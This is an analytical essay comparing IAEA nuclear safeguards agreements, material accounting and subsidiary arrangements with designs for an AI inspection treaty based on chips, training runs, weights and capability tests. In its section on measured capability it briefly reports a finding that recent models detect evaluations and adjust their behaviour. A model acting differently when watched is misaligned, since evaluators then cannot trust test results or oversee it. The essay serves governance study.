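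This structure led to delays. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) lists states alphabetically with the dates their agreements took effect. Comparing these with the dates the states joined the NPT shows that five of the first eight missed their deadlines. Algeria was about six months late, Afghanistan almost six years, Antigua and Barbuda nearly ten years, and Andorra and Angola at least twelve years each. Even a signed agreement could take decades to enter into force. Gabon signed its agreement in December 1979 and brought it into force in March 2010, according to IAEA records.

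The backlog has now almost gone. According to Hiroshima for Peace, eight parties still had no agreement in September 2021, all of them with little nuclear material or no nuclear activities. Three remained at the end of 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian report on the agency's annual safeguards statement. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. Somalia had joined the treaty in 1970, and the IAEA lists its agreement as in force since 10 April 2026, which is some 54 years after the deadline.

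That appears to leave one party, Equatorial Guinea. The Board has approved a text for it, but the IAEA's legal office lists no concluded agreement in records last updated in March 2026.

Most of these delays did little harm, since there was almost nothing to inspect. One exception was North Korea, which joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had an agreement in force by June 1987. The IAEA first sent it the wrong model agreement, which covered only listed items, and then allowed it another eighteen months. The agreement took effect only in April 1992. By then, North Korea had been running a reactor at Yongbyon since 1986 and had made plutonium that no inspector had measured.

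An agreement in force can also have little practical effect. States with little or no nuclear material may add a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection procedures. Under the original wording, a state does not have to send the IAEA an initial report of its material, and the agency is not allowed to verify anything there, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The Board revised this wording in 2005, but it cannot amend an existing agreement without the state's consent. According to Sada El-Balad, 11 states still had the old version at the end of 2025.

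### An AI treaty and its model agreement

If governments split an AI regime in the same way, the treaty should contain the decisions that only governments and parliaments can take: the promise to accept inspection, its purpose, its geographical reach, the deadlines and the terms of withdrawal. The NPT's formula of territory, jurisdiction and control would work well for geographical reach. It would cover an American developer's training run in Virginia, and one in Abu Dhabi if the United States controlled it, though lawyers would argue over whether a private company's overseas data centre meets that test.

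The purpose of NPT inspections is harder to adapt to AI. NPT inspectors verify a specific promise, that nuclear material does not go into weapons, and no comparable international promise about AI exists. A duty to let inspectors verify that a developer's models are "safe" would set no clear limit on inspections, so developers could not show that a request goes too far. A narrower promise would work better. For example, a state could promise that every developer in the country reports its largest training runs and protects the resulting weights to an agreed standard. Inspectors could then check whether the reports are true and complete and whether the protection works.

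The treaty should also include a version of Article III's ban on supply, as Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement does, and extend it to rented computing power. It should state explicitly that a buyer's inspection agreement must cover all of the buyer's large-scale AI development, not just the chips in the shipment, because nuclear exporters disagreed about the equivalent point for more than twenty years.

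The model agreement would then set out what developers must report, which tests the inspecting body may run, how it appoints inspectors and protects trade secrets, who pays, and how the parties settle disputes. Numbers that will soon be out of date, such as the size of a reportable training run, belong in this agreement or in the technical arrangements below it, with a simplified procedure for changing them. To avoid having to update the rules country by country, as happened with the old small quantities protocols, the model could let the inspecting body's governing board update certain numbers for all parties at once, within limits set by the treaty. Some governments would see this as giving the board unlimited power, so the limits would need to be tight.

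The agreement should also oblige the testing body to inspect, as paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 does. A body that depends on developers' goodwill has an incentive to be lenient with them.

### Who signs for the inspectors

The IAEA can sign agreements because it is an international organisation with its own legal standing. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so the United Kingdom would be the party to any agreement on its inspections. This matters because INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA to pass what it learns to any state, and the institute is itself part of one. The US government would have to assume that whatever a British inspector learnt at OpenAI might reach British ministers, and perhaps British intelligence.

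National inspectors can still work if both sides inspect. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's missile plants, and Soviet inspectors spent years at the gates of a privately owned factory in Magna, Utah. A joint commission handled disputes. Britain could offer the United States a similar arrangement, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the exchange would be lopsided, since Google is American and most of the leading developers are in the United States.

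Bilateral agreements also multiply quickly. If ten countries each wanted to inspect the other nine, they would need 45 agreements, and a developer might receive nine foreign teams asking much the same questions. With an international testing body, the countries would need only ten agreements. The body would also give inspectors a governing board to report to, which two governments would otherwise have to create themselves.

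Governments that will not let foreign evaluators do the main testing could adopt a compromise like Euratom's. The American evaluator would test American models and check developers' records, and an international body would verify its findings by repeating a sample of the tests and visiting some sites. The European Union could join as a bloc, with its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, in Euratom's role. Other governments would probably soon demand equal treatment, as Japan did with the IAEA. They would have a good case only if their evaluators were competent and independent of the developers, so the model agreement should specify how the international body will judge that.

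### Missing the deadline

An AI treaty would probably have few members with large developers, so a single late agreement could leave a large share of the world's most advanced AI outside inspection. Such a delay would resemble North Korea's rather than Somalia's. Eighteen months would also be a long wait when new models can appear within a few months of each other, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in 2026.

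The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons kept the NPT's timetable. It gives a member without nuclear weapons eighteen months to bring a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Guinea-Bissau, which had gone without an agreement since joining the NPT in 1976, met the newer deadline with more than a year to spare, according to the Monitor's *States Parties*. The newer deadline may have helped, though many other states were also bringing overdue agreements into force at the time.

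The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the problem by putting its inspection rules in an annex to the treaty itself. A country that joins accepts them at once, and detailed agreements for particular sites can follow. Inspections began in June 1997, weeks after the convention took effect.

An AI treaty could combine the two approaches by attaching the model agreement as an annex that applies automatically to any state that has not concluded its own agreement by the deadline. The main objection is that this makes joining harder, because a government would have to accept the standard terms in advance. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate would have to approve them along with the treaty. The automatic terms would also lack rules for particular sites, and without those rules an inspector could do serious damage in a working data centre.

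Both concerns are reasons for modest automatic terms rather than none. The terms could require developers to report their largest training runs, let the testing body evaluate models remotely, and allow a few site visits a year under general rules. A state that wanted terms better suited to its own developers would have a reason to finish negotiating. Automatic terms would probably not have brought inspectors into Yongbyon in 1987, because North Korea could have refused to admit them. But a refusal would have put it in open breach of its inspection duties almost five years before its agreement took effect.

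## What is under safeguards, and what the AI equivalent could be

Every duty in a safeguards agreement depends on the definition of nuclear material. States report this material and the IAEA inspects it, so a workshop that makes parts for enrichment machines but holds no uranium is not subject to ordinary inspections. An AI agreement would need to define its own safeguarded object, the thing whose presence triggers declaration and inspection. That choice would determine which companies have duties and what inspectors could count.

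### The nuclear definition and its limits

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement of 1972, takes its definition of nuclear material from Article XX of the IAEA's Statute, which has two categories. "Special fissionable material" covers plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium with a larger share of the isotopes 235 or 233 than natural uranium has. "Source material", from which a state would make these, covers natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, as metal, alloy, chemical compound or concentrate.

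The Board may add to either list, but an addition binds a state with a comprehensive agreement only after that state accepts it. In 1999 the Board considered neptunium and americium, two elements that form in reactor fuel. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the Board judged that neptunium posed considerably less risk than uranium or plutonium, and that americium posed practically none. It chose voluntary monitoring instead of changing the definition.

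Under INFCIRC/153, full safeguards begin when nuclear material pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Paragraph 33 excludes mining and ore processing. Under paragraph 34, a state must tell the IAEA when it imports uranium or thorium that has not reached this stage, or exports any to a state without nuclear weapons, unless the material is for a non-nuclear purpose. Inspectors therefore do not have to account for millions of tonnes of rock, but under this agreement alone a state can stockpile concentrate it produces itself without reporting it.

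A state can ask the IAEA to exempt material from safeguards. Some exemptions depend on use, such as those for gram quantities inside measuring instruments, or for plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that powers spacecraft and is too hot for practical weapons. Others depend on amount, with limits carried over from the older item-specific agreements of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, ten tonnes of natural uranium and twenty tonnes of thorium. These limits apply to the total exempt in the country at any time, so a state can't exempt more by spreading material over many laboratories. If exempt material is stored or processed with safeguarded material, safeguards on it resume.

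Under a comprehensive agreement, as under the item-specific ones, safeguards end once the IAEA determines that material is used up or beyond recovery. They also end when another state takes over responsibility for exported material. A state can't swap one batch for another, as it could under an item-specific agreement, because the comprehensive agreement already covers everything it could offer in exchange.

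Paragraph 14 also lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses that the NPT does not forbid, such as submarine reactors. The state must tell the IAEA and make clear that the use breaks no promise to keep that material peaceful and that the material will not be used to make nuclear weapons. The two sides then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply. The state must tell the agency the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, but it does not need the agency's approval for the military activity or have to share classified knowledge of it. Safeguards resume only when the material returns to peaceful use. Brazil in 2022 and Australia in 2023 opened talks on such arrangements for their planned submarines.

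### Significant quantities and the material balance

The objective that INFCIRC/153 gives inspectors is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The text defines neither phrase, and the IAEA later supplied numbers for both. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Timeliness depends on how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts. The Glossary gives these values:

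| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as pure compounds, 1–3 months in used fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |
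| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

No exemption exceeds one significant quantity of the material. The limit for natural uranium is exactly one significant quantity, and the limit for plutonium is one-eighth of a significant quantity.

The IAEA's significant quantities are based partly on policy as well as physics. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) objects to the common view that they are the minimum amounts of material needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and because the agency is chronically short of money, any revision leads to a dispute among its members.

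To find out whether a significant quantity has gone missing, inspectors check a balance for each material balance area, a zone in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves and remains:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the stock the operator measures at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 200 kilograms, receives 800 and ships 790. Its books should show 210 kilograms. If the staff measure 207, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

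That does not prove theft, because powder sticks to pipes and scales are imperfect. The Glossary puts the expected uncertainty for this type of plant at 0.5 per cent, or about 4 kilograms on 800. But a thief who took 3 kilograms a year would have a significant quantity in under three years, so the IAEA also adds up the results over several periods. The problem is worse at large plants. The expected uncertainty at a reprocessing plant is 1 per cent, so a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there cannot rely on an annual balance, and need more frequent checks as well as seals and cameras.

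Material that comes in separate, countable pieces is much easier to account for than bulk material. The fuel in a power reactor, for example, sits in assemblies that an inspector can count and identify. The material unaccounted for (MUF) should therefore be zero, and any other result means that somebody has made a mistake or removed material.

### What makes a good trigger

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that inspectors follow uranium and plutonium rather than bomb designs because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a weapon, while design and assembly are relatively simple. The material is also fairly rare and emits radiation.

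A good legal trigger, on this account, has four properties. It is necessary to the dangerous activity, so nobody can avoid it by choosing another method. It comes in units that two parties can count and agree on. It is hard to copy, so the count stays accurate. It is detectable, so a state that hides some risks being caught. Nuclear material does well on all four, though highly enriched uranium in a sealed container is harder to detect at a distance than its radioactivity suggests. The candidates for AI do well on some of these properties and badly on others.

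### Training runs above a threshold

To decide when AI duties apply, lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California used the same figure in a law later that year.

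A compute threshold is attractive because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that training compute corresponds to performance, with occasional surprising leaps, so lawmakers can set a threshold to target the level of performance that worries them. Crossing it can then trigger a duty to report or evaluate the model.

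A training run is an event, so an inspector can't weigh it like nuclear material. The inspector has to work out how much computation it used from the number of chips, their speed, how fully they were used and for how long.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that developers have used widely since 2023, has a top speed of 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or about 10¹⁵. The 990 trillion figure comes from *Article II*, part of a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. One chip running for ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, therefore delivers about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A developer needs about 3,200 chips to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, or 32,000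 to reach 10²⁶.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. At 8-bit precision the H100 runs about twice as fast, so 1,600 chips would be enough to reach 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's newer B200 is somewhat more than twice as fast as the H100 at the same precision, so about 1,400 would be enough. A developer that ran the chips for a year instead of ninety days would need only 800 H100s. An agreement that converts a compute threshold into a number of chips therefore also has to fix a period and a precision.

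All these numbers are small by the standards of the leading developers. The Colossus data centre in Memphis, which xAI opened in 2024, began with about 100,000 H100s. On the same assumptions, it could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days and 10²⁶ in a month, and developers have since built larger sites. Such speed makes timely detection harder, because an inspector who visited every ninety days could miss thirty runs of 10²⁵ FLOP between visits. Periodic inspection might suit a site with 3,000 chips, but the largest sites would need instruments that record continuously.

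### Chips and the sites that hold them

An agreement could safeguard the chips, since the size of a training run depends on them. They meet most of the tests. No developer has trained a leading model without thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. They have serial numbers, so accounting for them is more like counting fuel assemblies than weighing powder. If a data centre starts with 20,000 chips, receives 4,000 and returns 500 faulty ones, its books should show 23,500. If an inspector finds 23,460, 40 are missing, and the inspector can use the serial numbers to identify them.

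*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a confidential "hardware inventory report" modelled on the itemised lists that states send to the IAEA. The report would cover chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand it. An inspection agreement is meant to remove this legal obstacle.

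The main weakness of chips as an object of safeguards is that they are hard to detect. An idle chip emits nothing distinctive, and a van could carry hundreds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes starting from a declared and inspected stock and tracking chips through the supply chain from manufacture, rather than relying on finding secret data centres later.

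An inspector who knows where the chips are still does not know what they were used for. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records its chips' work and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This is a material balance for computing time and, as at a reprocessing plant, a small percentage error at a large site can hide a significant amount. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in ninety days. If inspectors can verify 95 per cent of them, the other 5 per cent amounts, on the assumptions above, to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a run above the EU's threshold. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same percentage error would be a tenth of that, well below the threshold.

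A verifier could narrow the gap by re-running a sample of the declared work in a computing centre that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding power meters and similar sensors to estimate the site's total computing, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. Much of this equipment does not exist yet or has never been tested against a determined cheat. Given access, inspectors could count chips now, but they could not yet account for chip-hours to a standard that a suspicious government would accept.

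Large computing sites are easier to find than loose chips because they use a lot of power and give off heat. But a developer can use distributed training to split the work on one model among several sites that each look unremarkable. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a site with 5,000 chips, which could take part in such a run. They conclude that inspectors facing a well-resourced state may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

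Proposals differ on how small a cluster safeguards should cover. The If Anyone Builds It draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a threshold chosen partly to fit its limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft's Article IV requires no oversight, and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, so the lower threshold would cover university departments and hospitals. That might make sense for a treaty that bans frontier training everywhere. A threshold in the thousands would be enough to begin with for an agreement that lets inspectors into the leading developers, provided it counts a company's chips across all its sites, much as INFCIRC/153 counts exempt material across a whole country.

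### Weights and measured capability

Model weights are more directly tied to the danger than chips are, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. But material accounting doesn't work for weights, because someone can copy them without anything going missing from the inventory.

Inspectors could still help protect weights by checking containment. Under INFCIRC/153, seals and cameras complement accountancy, but for weights, containment would have to be the main measure and accountancy the complement. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to stop the weights from leaving a data centre, combined with close monitoring of the centre. Inspectors would then test locks and access records, but they could not confirm afterwards that there was still only one copy of the weights in the world.

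Governments care about what a model can do, such as break into a power grid, rather than whether its training took 10²⁵ operations. A duty that began when a model was measured to have a dangerous ability would exempt harmless large models and cover dangerous small ones. Baker gives the example of a rule that would stop training once a model's offensive cyber abilities reached a set level on an objective benchmark.

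If the duty depends on a model's capabilities, somebody must test the model before anyone knows whether the duty applies, and a developer who wants to avoid it can test badly or late. The result varies with the tools and time the testers give the model, whereas two competent laboratories that weigh the same plutonium will get nearly the same answer. The model may also distort the result. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this. Capability tests are therefore better suited to deciding what should happen to a model already under inspection.

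### Starting points and military use

An AI agreement would need to define the point at which safeguards begin, as nuclear agreements do for uranium processed from concentrate. Its negotiators would certainly ask for a military-use exclusion like the one in paragraph 14. The consequences of both provisions would depend on what is being safeguarded.

| Safeguarded object | Where full duties would start | Effect of an exclusion for military use |
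|---|---|---|
| Chips | When a finished chip leaves the factory that packages and tests it | Inspectors know how many chips the state withdrew, but not what they do |
| Large sites | When installed chips exceed a set capacity | Whole defence data centres drop out, with any civilian work inside them |
| Training runs | When a developer schedules a run above the threshold | Inspectors learn of neither the run nor the model |
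| Weights | When the developer first saves a model trained above the threshold | The military takes a copy, and the civilian original stays under inspection |
| Measured capability | When a test shows the ability in question | The models likeliest to have dangerous abilities escape the test |

For chips, the equivalent of ore and concentrate would be silicon wafers and the machines that process them. Under the nuclear rule, a state might only have to report trade in these, which may be too lenient. If Anyone Builds It points out that chips last only a few years, while manufacturing equipment can supply new ones for many years, including after a state has left the treaty. Its draft therefore proposes stricter controls on sales of the equipment than on sales of the chips.

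Excluding military uses would weaken AI inspections more than it weakens nuclear safeguards. A submarine uses up its fuel slowly, and the IAEA knows how much went in. Chips come back from a defence data centre in working order, and may have been used there to train a model that the government can keep or give to a company. AI also lacks the NPT's line between permitted and forbidden military uses, and the US Defense Department buys models from the same developers that sell them to the public. A developer with a defence contract could ask its government to declare a training run military to avoid inspection.

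Governments will not sign an agreement that opens their military computing to foreigners, so some exclusion is probably unavoidable. Under a tolerable exclusion, the state would still declare how many chips it had withdrawn from inspection and for how long, without saying why. A model trained on those chips would come under inspection on its first civilian use. Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It* is stricter. It allows different verification methods at sensitive sites but does not exempt them, and if inspectors cannot obtain enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. The Pentagon and the Chinese army seem unlikely to agree to that unless they come to fear AI much more than either has shown.

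### Can hardware stand in for capability?

Much of the wider dispute over the nuclear analogy is about whether AI has anything like plutonium. Critics say it does not, because physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, while the compute needed for a given AI ability falls quickly as developers learn. The law firm Cravath (2026) warns that definitions based on FLOP might not last, because leading developers have trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones needed.

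If training efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using an eighth of the compute, or about 400 H100s for ninety days. Thousands of organisations could afford that. Developers could also stay below the threshold through distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, and a thief who copies the weights needs no training run. Developers also improve models after the main training run, and by giving them more time to work on each answer. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement may eventually have to cover these uses of compute as well.

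The usual reply is that hardware can still be counted whatever programmers discover, and that governments can revise the thresholds. Baker would update the threshold as efficiency improves so that it keeps covering high-risk development. This reply has considerable merit, because efficiency gains also help the companies with the most chips. The most capable models will therefore probably still come from large sites, and those are the models government evaluators most want to see first. Distillation also requires a strong model to copy from. If inspectors examine that model before its release, they learn what models distilled from it may soon be able to do, even if they never see those models.

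But the reply works better for discovering a new danger than for containing an old one. Once a dangerous ability needs only 400 chips, lowering the threshold covers so many owners that inspection becomes closer to general policing of computers. Counting hardware can give governments a few years' warning, but it cannot keep an ability scarce for decades, as control of plutonium has helped to do. Even during those few years, a verified number does not guarantee safety. Baker and colleagues observe that proving a run stayed under a limit, or that a model scored below one, does not establish whether the limit addresses the risk.

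On balance, chips are the best thing to account for, and large training runs are the best trigger for examining a model. A state would declare its chips and large sites, and developers would report training runs above the threshold. Evaluators would then examine the resulting models, and their findings on capability would determine any further duties.

Revising the threshold would be harder than its supporters tend to assume. The IAEA has kept its significant quantity for plutonium at 8 kilograms, largely because a lower figure would cost more, while a US government department uses 4 kilograms. INFCIRC/153 also makes loosening easier than tightening. The Board can raise the exemption limits for every state at once, but it needs each state's acceptance to extend the definition of nuclear material. An AI agreement would need to make tightening easier, with a threshold that falls on a fixed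 schedule unless the governing board votes to keep it, and a budget for inspectors that grows as the threshold falls.

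## Subsidiary arrangements and facility attachments: where access is defined

A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, but it does not name individual buildings or specify which rooms and scales inspectors should check or how long they should stay. The state and the IAEA settle those details in the subsidiary arrangements. The general part of these arrangements covers countrywide matters, such as contact points and deadlines. Each plant has its own facility attachment, which sets where routine inspectors go, what they do there and how often they come.

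Rockwood explains that the two sides agree on these documents by exchanging letters. There is no signing ceremony, and the Board of Governors does not review them. The IAEA usually drafts them from standard texts, which keeps the terms similar across countries. Under paragraph 40 of the IAEA's INFCIRC/153, the two sides must try to bring the arrangements into force within 90 days of the agreement itself.

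### One plant, from drawings to doors

The plutonium fuel plant in the earlier example receives 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and ships 790. Before inspectors can do anything useful there, the state has to give the IAEA the plant's design information. This includes the plant's location, purpose, capacity and general layout, the route nuclear material takes through the building, and the operator's procedures for measuring and counting it. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum it needs. If the state considers some drawings especially sensitive, IAEA staff can study them on the state's premises and leave them there.

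The staff then use the drawings to divide the plant into material balance areas. A sensible division here would be a store for incoming powder, the production line, and a store for finished fuel. They also choose points for measuring the material as it passes. If a production step involves a trade secret, the state can ask for a special balance area around it, so that inspectors can check what goes in and out without watching the process.

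Inspectors may also visit to compare the building with the drawings, a check called design information verification. They look for pipes or doors missing from the drawings, since material could leave through them unmeasured. They can repeat the check throughout the plant's life, and the state must report relevant modifications early enough for the IAEA to adjust its procedures.

All this goes into the attachment as a list of strategic points, which together give inspectors all the information they need under normal conditions. During routine inspections, they have access "only to the strategic points specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements" and to the plant's records. If an inspector wants to see inside a workshop across the yard that isn't on the list, the attachment gives no right to enter. The IAEA would have to seek a special inspection or use the Additional Protocol, if the state has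 one.

Confining inspectors to chosen points protects trade secrets, and it is technically reasonable as long as all the material passes through those points. A facility attachment does not protect against a second production line that the state never declared.

At the strategic points, inspectors may examine the records, measure the material and check that the scales work. They may watch the staff take samples and obtain duplicates for their own laboratory. They may bring instruments, but they may install equipment permanently or seal containers only if the arrangements provide for it. They may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, so an inspector who wants a container moved must ask the operator.

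The plant must keep its records for at least five years, including the accounts of every batch and the operating data behind them, such as tank calibrations. The state reports changes in the stock within 30 days of the end of the month they occurred in, so the IAEA might not hear until 30 April about a shipment that left on 1 March. The state also sends a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. It must report without delay if it suspects a loss above a limit set in the arrangements, or if a broken seal or similar failure could have let someone remove material.

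### Visits, notice and the ceiling on effort

The first inspections under a new agreement are ad hoc. Inspectors use them to check the state's initial report of its material and any changes since, and later to check material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived. Once the facility attachment is in force, most visits are routine inspections, in which inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records and the records with the material. The minimum notice depends on the purpose of the visit and on what the plant contains.

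| Visit | Minimum notice to the state |
|---|---|
| Ad hoc, to check the initial report or later changes | One week |
| Ad hoc, to check imports and exports | 24 hours |
| Design information verification | One week |
| Routine, at sealed stores and plants other than reactors that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 24 hours |
| Routine, elsewhere | One week |
| Unannounced routine | None |

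The plutonium fuel plant gets a day's notice, which names the inspectors, the plant and the dates. The IAEA may also make some of its routine inspections there without notice, choosing them at random. It must take account of the plant's operating schedule and, where practicable, tell the state the general periods in which to expect visits. An operator may therefore know that inspectors will come in the spring without knowing the day.

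Paragraph 80 limits how much routine inspection a state has to accept. The unit is the man-day, on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours, and 300 man-days make a man-year. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, apart from reactors and sealed stores, the annual maximum is

30 × √E man-days

where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, an effective kilogram is an ordinary kilogram. Throughput is what a plant ships in a year at its normal capacity, which is 790 kilograms in this case. The square root of 790 is about 28.1, so the ceiling is about 843 man-days, or 2.8 man-years. Two inspectors could be there every day of the year with more than 100 man-days to spare.

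Because of the square root, a plant with four times the throughput gets only twice the inspection. When E is below 225, a minimum of 1.5 man-years (450 man-days) applies instead.

Less sensitive plants have much lower ceilings on inspection. A reactor's ceiling is one sixth of a man-year, or 50 man-days, whatever its size. A plant making ordinary reactor fuel has a ceiling of 100 + 0.4 × E man-days. For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, E is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant that ships 300 tonnes a year at 4 per cent therefore has an E of 480 and a ceiling of 292 man-days.

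Rockwood notes that the IAEA can distribute routine inspection effort among plants of the same category. A state with ten reactors has an allowance of 500 man-days for all of them, and the IAEA could use 100 of those at one reactor that worries it. The state can ask for consultations if it thinks the agency is concentrating unduly on particular plants. In practice, inspectors should rarely approach the ceiling, because INFCIRC/153 also requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed to be effective. A plant with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year.

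### Before the attachment, and behind it

A state cannot keep inspectors out by refusing to finish its facility attachments. Until the state and the IAEA have specified the strategic points, inspectors making ad hoc visits may go to any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. Both sides therefore have a reason to finish negotiating. The operator is usually better off with an attachment because inspectors may then go to fewer places, and the IAEA gets an agreed right to install cameras or apply seals.

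The IAEA treats the finished arrangements as confidential. An attachment shows where a plant keeps its plutonium, how material moves through the building and where the cameras are, information that would interest thieves and competitors. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the agency has accepted weaker terms in one country than in another.

Ford (2012) points out that these arrangements contain most of the operational details of safeguards everywhere. If a government could set them aside at will, its safeguards agreement would remain in force, but very little of it could be carried out. Iran tried to set aside part of its arrangements in 2007.

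### Modified Code 3.1

Code 3.1 of the general part sets when a state must send design information for a new plant. INFCIRC/153 requires only that this happen "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced". For about two decades, the standard code normally set the deadline at 180 days before the plant was due to first receive nuclear material.

An enrichment plant or reactor takes years to build. Under the 180-day rule, a state could lawfully keep one secret until it was almost complete, leaving inspectors six months to plan their work around walls and pipes that were already in place. In February 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's clandestine programme, the Board decided that "as early as possible" meant as soon as a state decided to build a plant, authorise its construction or modify it. The state would then send fuller details as the design developed. The new rule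 became known as modified Code 3.1.

The Board could reinterpret the phrase by itself, but each state had to agree to change its own arrangements. Iran agreed by letter on 26 February 2003, exactly eleven years after the Board's decision. In March 2007 it announced that it was suspending the new code. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran* quotes a government spokesman who described the suspension as a response to UN sanctions and said it would last until the Security Council sent Iran's nuclear file back to the IAEA.

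The IAEA answered on 30 March, a day after Iran's letter. It relied on Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*, 1974), which lets the two sides extend or change the arrangements "by agreement". Iran could not modify them alone, and nothing in the safeguards agreement allowed it to suspend them.

Iran's main defence was that its parliament had never ratified the modified code. Ford replies convincingly that parliament had ratified the safeguards agreement, including Article 39, and so had already accepted that officials would settle the details with the IAEA. South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1* adds that an Iranian official in 2011 dismissed the code as "merely a suggestion".

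Scholars have disagreed about whether subsidiary arrangements bind a state. According to *Acton vs Joyner* (Persbo, 2010), James Acton treated them as contracts between the state and the IAEA, while Dan Joyner concluded that they may have no legal force. Persbo leaned towards Acton's view because the safeguards agreement would mean little without the arrangements, and because the agreement provides for them to "enter into force", as contracts do. He still thought it debatable whether Iran had broken its agreement with the agency.

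The IAEA's legal adviser was more cautious than the agency's public statements might suggest. In the *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), prepared for the Board, the adviser found that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with its obligations under the subsidiary arrangements. But the agency had accepted the old code as satisfying the safeguards agreement for some 22 years before 1992, so the adviser found it difficult to call a return to that code a breach of the safeguards agreement itself.

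The adviser was firmer about Iran's refusal to let inspectors check the design of a reactor under construction at Arak. Iran argued that such a visit was premature under the old code. The adviser replied that Code 3.1 governs when a state sends information, not when inspectors may verify it. The right to verify is in Article 48 of the safeguards agreement, so refusing the visit was inconsistent with the agreement. How seriously the IAEA could treat a violation therefore depended partly on whether the drafters had put the duty in the agreement or in the subsidiary arrangements.

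That became important in September 2009, when the world learned of a second Iranian enrichment plant, in a mountain near Qom. If only the old code applied, Iran could argue that it had no duty to declare the plant until six months before uranium arrived, whereas the modified code required a declaration as soon as Iran decided to build. Acton argued in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2009) that Iran had broken its obligations either way. If construction began before March 2007, as the United States claimed, Iran was still applying the modified code by its own account. If Iran decided to build after that, the modified code still applied because Iran had no power to suspend it.

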